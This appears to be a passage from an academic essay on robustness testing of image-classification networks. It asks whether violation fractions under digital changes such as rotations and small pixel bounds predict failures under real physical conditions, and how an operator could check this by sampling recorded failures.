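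Any realistic test set has practically no volume in pixel space, so small volume isn't a fault in itself. Almost every point in that space is noise that no camera would record, and Durand and colleagues picture natural images as a thin, curved surface within it. The objection is stronger for real images that lie near the curve of rotated copies but not on it. If such an image differs from a rotated copy only by faint independent noise, the √d result suggests that the label will usually stay the same. But a shadow or a raindrop changes many neighbouring pixels together, and the violation fraction for rotation doesn't measure whether such changes flip the label.

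Defenders of these tests usually reply that rotations, shifts and lighting changes do occur, and that engineers can name them in a requirement. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a draft ISO/IEC standard from 2022 that defines a network's domain by attributes of its environment. Camera angle is one such attribute, but a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value corresponds to nothing an operator could observe. Theau and Ducoffe link camera rolls of 2 degrees to standard turbulence and 30 degrees to the physical limits of evasive manoeuvres. An engineer could require a position error below 1,000 metres at every roll up to 2 degrees, test the network, and later check flight records to see whether the roll stayed within 2 degrees.

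This reply holds only if failures under digital changes predict failures under the physical changes they represent. To test this directly, a researcher could photograph the same scenes at known angles and light levels, apply matching digital changes to one photograph of each scene, and compare the two violation fractions image by image. Baek and colleagues have photographs suitable for testing exposure this way, but they compare average accuracies between test sets. Comparing networks would also require correcting for clean accuracy.

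Those who raise the objection need failures from actual use that occurred while every named parameter was within its range. A few examples would show only that such failures exist, which hardly anyone disputes, so their share of all failures matters more. An operator could draw failures at random from its records and check whether a digital change within the stated range reproduces each one. If all 59 failures in a sample of 59 can be reproduced, the named changes miss fewer than 5% of failures, with 95% confidence. If only half can be reproduced, lowering the violation fraction to zero would still leave about half of the failures.
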